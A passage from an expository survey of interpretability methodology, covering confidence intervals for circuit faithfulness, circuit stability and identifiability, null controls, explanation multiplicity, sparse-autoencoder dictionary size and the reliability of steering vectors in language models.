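For a margin *δ* of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the required number of runs is ln(40)/0.005, or about 738. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

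This rule is not valid if a researcher checks the result every hundred runs and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. To allow repeated checks, Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each run, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain *θ*. The simplest version divides the 5% risk among all possible checks. A margin of 0.05 then requires 4,172 runs instead of 738.

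A more efficient version uses the example of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate value of *θ*. If the candidate is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every candidate against which the gambler reaches 20 units. It shrinks quickly when scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, this method reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

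Researchers who test many circuits and report the best need stricter intervals. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% risk by the number of circuits tested. With 20 circuits, a margin of 0.05 then takes 1,337 runs per circuit under the fixed-number rule. Researchers may look for failures by sampling some interventions more often than declared, as long as they reweight the results to match the declared distribution.

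### What a certified score covers

Asiaee tested the procedure on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, to see whether simplified versions with fewer units in one layer respond to interventions in the same way as the original. Each run replaces some activations for one image with those for another, making matching changes in both networks. The swap probability is the chance that any given unit's activation is replaced. Fidelity is the share of runs in which the two networks then choose the same digit.

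| How the layer was cut from 512 units to 256 | Fidelity at swap probability 0.1 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At a swap probability of 0.1, the procedure certified all three networks as having a fidelity of at least 0.90. At 0.5, no network with units removed reached that level. The claim that a simplified network is faithful is therefore incomplete without the swap probability.

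The choice of metric mattered only under severe interventions. Asiaee compared digit agreement with two measures of distance between the outputs, one of them based on KL divergence. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, all the estimates were between 0.94 and 0.99 and their intervals overlapped, so the metrics could not be distinguished. At 0.5, digit agreement gave 0.674 and the KL-based score gave 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap.

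A score can be certified without establishing the mechanism behind it. Asiaee also scored IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads by copying their clean activations into a corrupted run and measuring the fraction of the lost logit difference that this restored. Every circuit scored between 0.959 and 0.972. The smallest, which contained only the three name movers, scored 0.964, and the procedure certified that its score was above 0.90 after 110 runs. But the name movers' clean activations already contain what earlier heads computed, so the score shows that restoring three heads is enough to recover the answer, not how the model computes it. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a declared quantity from establishing that an explanation captures the causal structure.

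Requiring scores to lie between 0 and 1 removes extreme values, but it also hides any overshoot, such as the IOI circuit's on prompts that name Mary three times. Asiaee calculates recovery separately for each prompt and counts anything above 1 as 1. In the two-prompt example, this changes 200% to 100% and gives an average of 87.5%.

### Whether new data would give the same circuit

An interval around a circuit's score treats the circuit as fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) asked how much the circuit itself would change with different data or settings. Automated searches typically score every connection on each prompt, average the scores, and keep the connections whose average is above a cut-off. A small change in an average can therefore add or remove a connection.

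The scores vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's exact effect on individual prompts in GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the faster gradient-based approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then searched for circuits on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To imitate collecting new data, they used the bootstrap, which resamples the original prompts at random with repeats allowed. They did this 100 times and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

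| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Shared connections, for two circuits of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 |

Surprisingly, resampling the prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. This may be partly because a bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average, so each search uses less varied data.

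Search settings could matter even more. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two searches that differed in the averaging rule (sum or median) and the type of replacement activation found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Both circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. On the IOI task, two versions of the search found circuits that shared a single connection, but both circuits disagreed with the model on roughly 70% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation.

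Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index across at least 100 bootstrap datasets, along with the variation in the circuit's error rate. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and all three averages in the table are below that. The study covers only one family of search methods and three simple tasks. The index also treats all connections as equally important, so a circuit whose main connections are stable could fail this test because its minor ones change. A low index is therefore a reason to check which connections keep reappearing before discarding the circuit.

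For each score, a validity record needs these entries:

- the metric's formula, with the separate values for the right and wrong answers
- the order of averaging and dividing, and any limits placed on the scores
- the spread of scores across prompts
- the result under a second metric
- the number of independent runs, the interval, and whether the researcher fixed that number in advance
- how many circuits or parts the researcher compared before choosing the one reported
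- for a circuit found by an automated search, the search settings and the bootstrap results

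## Checking whether other explanations pass the same tests

Even after a researcher fixes the inputs, ablation and metric, several explanations may pass the same tests. For example, the smallest of Asiaee's IOI circuits scored about as well as the largest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

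### Every explanation of a small network

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a complete search. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

More than one algorithm can tell whether exactly one of A and B is true. A network could check for "A or B" and for "A and B", then answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could check for "A without B" and for "B without A", then answer 1 if either is true.

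| Inputs A, B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms always give the right answer, but they compute different intermediate values. For example, when both inputs are 1, one algorithm's two checks are both true and the other's are both false.

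Méloux and colleagues searched the trained network in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork on its own and kept those that gave the right answer every time. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for logic gates that fitted its activations.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network.

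The search from circuits found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The search from algorithms found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Intervening on the network is a stricter test than comparing outputs, but it did not single out one algorithm or one location.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

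What this implies for language models is unclear. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Language models learn far more tasks, which may rule out some competing explanations, but they are also far larger, which may allow more. As a step towards more realistic networks, Méloux and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

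Preferring the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

An explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on new ones, so anyone who relies on an explanation beyond the original tests needs to know which others also passed them.

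### Null controls

Some methods return an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research and recommends null controls, in which researchers run their whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism they are looking for.

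In the paper's example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Its activations contained patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some accuracy. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case, because even a random network gives different words different activations, and the words carry information about the review. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy on a trained model with its accuracy on a random one, as well as with chance.

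Different controls answer different questions:

| Control | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with random weights | Whether the result depends on training at all |
| Random weights in one block | Whether it depends on what that block learned |
| A random rotation of the activations at one layer | Whether it depends on the particular directions found |
| Shuffled labels | Whether the method can fit labels that carry no information |
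| A partly trained version of the model | Whether the result appears before training is complete |

Several of these cost no more than one run of the model. To turn the comparison into a significance test, the researcher repeats a randomised control *B* times and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real model) / (1 + *B*)

If the real model beats all of 20 controls, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

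Makelov and colleagues ran a control of this kind on an MLP with random weights, and the search for a direction failed the control. Failing a null control is a strong warning, but passing one shows only that the finding depends on something the control removed. It does not rule out other explanations of the trained model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why rival explanations can pass the same tests. With probes and other predictive methods, many models can fit the same data, so restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps. With ablation and other causal methods, a network may contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, so trying more varied interventions helps. Adding a test can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that pass every test perfectly. If several still remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them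 as a set, because choosing one would be arbitrary.

### 15,840 specifications for one task

Most circuit studies choose one complete set of analysis choices, called a specification, and report the circuit it produces. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how often two analysts would report the same thing about the same model if they used different but defensible specifications. This matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a circuit is weak evidence in such a document if a second analyst would have described a different one.

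Mahale used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The study varied seven choices, taking every option from published software:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Search objective | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Corrupted prompts | 4, for the five ablation methods that use them |
| Metric | 4 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

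These options give 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the search objectives crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 8,279 (52.3%) yielded no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement. The standard version says whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible claims. Mahale summarised them with two numbers. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different claims, and the modal share is the proportion that give the commonest one:

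flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

modal share = largest *n* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of specifications that produced any claim, *n* is the number that produced a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. Suppose six of ten specifications produce one claim, three produce another and one produces a third. The sum is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 60%. The modal share is also 60%.

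In the study itself, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share 41.1%. The two commonest claims placed the same behaviour at opposite ends of the model:

| Claim | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 657 | 8.7% |
| The other six claims | 1,644 | 21.7% |

The circuits behind the claims also had little in common. For the median pair, only 4% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

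Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file with a regulator only if its modal share is at least 1 − *α*, where *α* is the tolerated disagreement. Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require modal shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The circuit claims failed at all three. Even the vaguest statement tested, which had two possible versions, had a modal share of only 72.9%.

With this criterion, a regulator does not have to decide which specification is right. But the criterion measures only agreement, so a false claim can pass if every method shares the same error. A true claim can also fail because the specifications measure different things. For example, one of Mahale's metrics scores what a circuit can do alone and another scores the damage from removing it, so two circuits can differ because the metrics measure different properties.

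### What fixing each choice achieves

Mahale also calculated the flip rate among specifications that share one choice:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Search objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Size threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
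| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The metric matters most, but analysts who agree on a metric still disagree more often than not. Fixing one choice removes little disagreement when six others can still change the claim, so the small figures do not show that the choices besides the metric are harmless. Writing down the full estimand fixes several choices at once, which would probably reduce disagreement further.

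The discarded specifications make the results harder to interpret, because some metrics rejected far more circuits than others. The metric based on the damage from removing a circuit kept 99.7% of its specifications, while the one based on the circuit's performance alone kept 22.1%. As a result, one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the claims.

Circuit size had an even larger effect than the metric. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same claim, and the counts show that this must be "early layers, distributed", the most common claim. These circuits each contain almost a third of the model's edges, and they make up two-thirds of the circuits that led to that claim. "Late layers, sparse" describes small circuits by definition, so much of the apparent conflict between early and late layers comes from comparing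 very large circuits with very small ones.

When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to an average of 27.1%. No pairs of circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to different claims, but between 34% and 58% of pairs did at each smaller size.

Comparing circuits of equal size also reversed the result of a null control. With all sizes pooled, the circuits disagreed more often than randomly chosen sets of edges (73.2% against 67.7%). At equal sizes, they disagreed less often (27.5% against 42.3%), so the searches had found real structure.

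All these figures come from one model and one task. Mahale planned a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and should then answer with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, or 75 circuits in all.

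The circuits looked different. Their average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from about 0.8 in the smallest model to less than 0.4 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. Several tests pointed the other way:

- Edges found in only one condition raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
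- In models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit.
- In the same models, the researchers replaced the activations at the last position with those from a prompt in another band. The output followed the new prompt at least 94% of the time.

Even repeated extractions within one band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three extractions, but each circuit worked about as well on the other extractions' test data as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for structural differences that do not reflect different computations.

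To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms.

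Transfer was better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, edges again transferred well between frequency bands, but rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models.

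The results also depend on how strictly a study scores its circuits. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge from any component with at least one selected edge, so information can travel along edges outside the circuit. For the edges shared by all five conditions, source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest (from about 12% to 97%). A record should give the edge-level score when the claim is about particular edges.

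### Why the two studies disagree

| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Search, ablation, metric, threshold, prompts | Word frequency and the sampled prompts |
| Size of circuits | 10 to 10,000 edges in one model | Similar within each model, such as averages of 1,331 to 1,478 edges in Pythia-160m |
| Agreement on which prompts a circuit gets right | 60% | 78% to 93% above 70 million parameters |
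| Agreement after allowing for chance | 0.015 | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands |

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether new inputs lead to a new mechanism, keeping the main search method and ablation the same throughout and using one threshold per model. Mahale tested whether other analysis choices lead to a different description, which could happen even if the circuit stays the same on new inputs.

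The circuits also differed in quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose thresholds that preserved performance on the task, and every circuit in their four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy across the circuit sizes ranged from 51%, about what guessing between two names would give, to 95%. Disagreement among circuits that can't do the task is weak evidence about whether good explanations disagree.

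The search method may explain part of this gap. Mahale used fast methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried such a method on the copying task, with the same number of edges as before, the circuits it found kept only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy. The circuits found by their main method kept 79% to 99%.

The last row of the table uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

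*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that each answer 95% of prompts correctly will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Kappa is 0 in that case and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. Mahale treats a kappa of 0.015 as evidence against phantom specialisation, arguing that interchangeable circuits should succeed on the same prompts. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found a kappa near zero even between circuits from the same band. A low kappa shows that two circuits make unrelated mistakes, which can happen if the searches that found them left out different minor edges of the same mechanism.

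Good transfer doesn't prove a shared mechanism either, because two different mechanisms can both give the right answer. The swapped activations are stronger evidence, but they only show that the model represents words from different bands in a similar way. The extracted circuits could still use different steps.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Repeating one careful search can produce different edges with the same function, and changing the search or the circuit's size can change what an analyst reports. It remains open whether different methods would give the same description if every circuit had to be faithful and of similar size.

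### Ties between attention heads

The rule for comparing circuits can create agreement as well as disagreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared the ten most important attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model where 75% of the weights were zero.

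On prompts that both models solved, the two lists of heads had a Jaccard index of 0.666, but most of that overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software chose the head that came first in its numbering. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, using the same models and scores, the index fell to 0.028. The original index is therefore weak evidence that the models share much of their mechanism.

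To see why, suppose that all 1,024 heads in each model had the same score. Choosing the ten lowest-numbered heads would give identical lists and an index of 1, while choosing ten at random would give an average index of about 0.005. In a separate analysis without ties at the cut-off, Sheng and Fu found an index of 0.006, very close to chance.

Overlap figures also need to be compared with a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu repeated their search on a single model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of edges, the index was 0.78 to 0.80. In the model with 75% of its weights set to zero, random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. In Mahale's study, two random circuits of 200 edges would have an index of about 0.003, so an average of 0.14 was about 45 times chance. A fixed minimum such as 0.8 can therefore be hard to reach in one study and barely above chance in another.

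### Features that change with dictionary size

Some mechanism claims are about directions found by a sparse autoencoder rather than heads or edges. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of these directions, called latents, and decomposes each activation into a sum of a few of them. Researchers then work out what each latent seems to represent. They choose the size of the dictionary, and different sizes give different latents.

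In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured how well the result reconstructed the model's activations. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information missing from the smaller dictionary. For example, 657 latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary had no close match in the 768-latent one, including a latent that responded to the phrase "make sure".

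Larger dictionaries can merge concepts as well as add missing pieces. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own latent and describe the blue square with one. Training rewards descriptions that use few latents, so it favours the combinations even though they add no information.

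Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the latents of a large dictionary. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany. To check the splits, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder accounted for 55% of the variation among the latents, so the split is only partial.

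Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, though they tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Anyone who claims that a model "has an Einstein feature" should therefore say which dictionary the feature came from.

### Recording the rivals

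For each claim, the record should include:

- the number of repeated extractions, and what changed between them
- the edges that most extractions share, and the edge-level score of this shared core on its own
- each rival explanation tested, its score on the same tests, and any intervention that told it apart from the published one
- for circuits found on different inputs, the score of each circuit on the other inputs
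- the null controls and their scores
- for any overlap figure, the random baseline and the rule for breaking ties
- if the researcher tried several specifications, the share that gave the published claim, the number that gave none, and the sizes of the circuits
- for a feature, the dictionary size, and whether a similar feature appeared at another size

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This can take a lot of compute. Extracting their 75 circuits for the copying task took about 447 hours of GPU time, not counting the search for suitable thresholds. A researcher who can run only one extraction can still describe the result accurately as a circuit that passes the stated tests, without claiming it is the only one.

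## Recording the conditions of a steering result

Like any mechanism claim, a steering result depends on the inputs, the metric and the model. It also depends on how the researchers made the steering vector and where they added it. The same vector can have the intended effect on one question and the opposite effect on another.

### Building and applying a steering vector

Most researchers build a steering vector from pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show the behaviour. The most studied recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2023. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, illustrates it with a dataset about preferring small rewards now to larger ones later:

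1. The model reads a question that offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars now.
2. The researcher appends the impatient answer, "B", and saves the activation at that token in a chosen layer.
3. The researcher appends "A" instead and saves the activation again.
4. The researcher subtracts the "A" activation from the "B" activation and averages this difference over many questions.

If **a**(*x*, *y*) is the activation for question *x* with answer *y*, the steering vector is

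**s** = average of [**a**(*x*, *y*⁺) − **a**(*x*, *y*⁻)]

where *y*⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and *y*⁻ is the other one. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of **s** at the same layer while the model runs:

steered **a** = **a** + *λ***s**

The multiplier *λ* sets the strength of the steering. With *λ* = 1, adding the vector moves the average activation for the patient answers onto the average for the impatient ones. The researcher also has to choose the layer and the token positions. Braun uses layer 13 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and adds the vector at every step as the model generates text.

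### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine systematically how the effect varies from one input to the next. They made vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality or attitudes, and tested the vectors on held-out questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

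One study measured the logit difference between the desired answer and the alternative at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line for each input. The slope of that line is the input's steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds 2 to the logit difference, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Every dataset contained some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs had them.

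Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some datasets were easier to steer when the desired answer was "A" and others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter was the desired answer in the training data. Many were also easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". Balancing the training data does not remove this bias, so a record should give the result for each answer format.

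Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well on the original prompts tended to keep working, with a rank correlation between the two settings of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. The vectors stayed in roughly the same order, but their effects were smaller on average, particularly in Qwen.

Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback when steering is used for safety, since the aim is often to produce behaviour the model does not normally show.

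### Seven prompt formats

One possible remedy is to use better training prompts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 of these datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat using seven prompt formats. The formats used different combinations of three elements: an appended answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The researchers built each vector from 250 training samples and tested it on 500 others, which all used the same plain format.

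Every format moved the logit difference in the desired direction when averaged over the datasets, and none was clearly the best. But steering moved about a third of the samples the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's thesis breaks the figures down by how steerable the datasets were. For the six most steerable, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the format. For the six least steerable, around half of the samples moved the wrong way, and some formats had a negative average effect.

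The vectors differed a great deal, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 between two vectors for the same behaviour (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The similar average results therefore don't show that the formats produced the same direction. The individual samples that were easy to steer also differed between formats, although the datasets that were easy to steer were largely the same.

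### Checking a vector before using it

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. Neither requires steering the model:

- Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector.
- Separation measures how far apart the two kinds of activation lie along the steering vector. The researcher projects every activation onto that direction and calculates *d*′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[(variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2].

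Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average would be (1, 0) and each similarity would be only 0.32. Both calculations produce a vector, but the second describes neither pair well.

To illustrate separation, suppose the two group means are 1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, *d*′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across the 36 datasets, those with higher values of either measure tended to have larger effects and fewer samples that moved in the wrong direction.

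A record should include the number of training pairs, *n*, because it affects directional agreement. Even if all the differences were perpendicular and equally long, each would have a cosine similarity of 1/√*n* with their average, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a stable vector, one whose cosine similarity with a vector from 500 pairs was above 0.95.

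A stable vector can still steer unreliably. Prompts with an instruction gave differences that agreed more closely in direction, and often produced a stable vector from only 10 pairs, but they did not steer better than the other formats. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but much less useful for choosing between formats.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best one was a signal-to-noise ratio:

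SNR = (length of **s**)² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations)

The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model, and it remained at 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Directional agreement predicted steerability almost as well. In artificial data where the researchers knew the concept's true direction, a high ratio also meant that the averaged vector was close to that direction. But the ratio's overall correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained, so the ratio can help rank candidate vectors but can't replace testing them.

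Both teams used multiple-choice questions and vectors made by averaging differences. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead used prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". Its check for predicting steering success applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer and measures how often the right token already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of concepts in matching formats, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. When the tasks had different formats, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

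This check can also help in choosing a layer. Researchers often steer at the middle of a model, but in Gemma-2-2B this had no effect on the factual concepts Billa tested, even though a trained probe could already decode the answers there. Steering worked only in later layers, where the model's own output step could decode the answers too. For refusal in a small Llama model, steering at the middle layer worked well.

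Some predictions about steering can be made only after the model starts writing. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts from the first few steps of a steered response whether steering will succeed. The classifier, built from 1.4 million labelled responses covering 150 concepts, reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on concepts left out of its training. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions for every type of outcome.

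### Three methods tested on more models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested whether three other steering methods work beyond the few models in the original studies. One was DoLa, which compares the model's predictions at an early layer and the last layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen. Even with the best settings they found, DoLa raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness in only two of ten models, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three.

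DoLa assumes that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually across its layers. But when Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, both stayed low and then rose at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with an early one therefore does little to identify the right answer.

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the model's activations. A task vector is a whole activation taken from a prompt with examples, and the researcher substitutes it for the activation in a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues tried these methods on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words, in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy under these methods with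 its accuracy when given five examples.

| Share of that accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% of model-task pairs | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The last two columns show the highest score from a search over settings, so they are optimistic. Even so, in about a quarter to a third of cases, neither method recovered half the accuracy.

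Two more assumptions failed in some models. The first, which function vectors depend on, is that a small number of heads carry the task. For naming capitals in Mistral-7B, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. The second, which both methods depend on, is that at least one layer will respond. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. A setting that worked in one model is therefore only a starting point for a search in another.

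### From multiple choice to free text

Multiple-choice scores can overstate a steering vector's effect on ordinary writing. Moving the logit difference from −5 to −2 counts as a large effect, but the model still chooses the other answer. The logit difference also ignores every token except the two answers, so it would not show that the model had become likely to produce nonsense. In free text, the vector acts on many tokens in a row, and small errors can build up.

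A multiple-choice result is still some evidence of how strongly the behaviour appears in free text. Bhattarai and Alhanai cite earlier work in which the two generally correlated. They did not measure fluency, and they note that a vector with well-separated activations could steer strongly while making the text worse.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors directly on free text, using 36 writing styles and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the target style and for coherence. For each vector, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the highest style score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above on five questions.

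Steering worked well in both models for bullet points, a formal tone and capitals for emphasis, but poorly for rhymes and screenplay format. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that styles are easier to steer when they affect the whole text and resemble what the models already write. Some vectors failed because they had little effect and others because they made the text incoherent, so a record should include scores for both effect and coherence.

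The researchers then used the same vectors for summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, although tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, since they used a different scoring model and scale for these tasks. Adding several vectors at once also weakened the styles and reduced coherence, whichever method they used to combine the vectors. A result for one vector therefore does not establish how it will work alongside others.

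### Side effects

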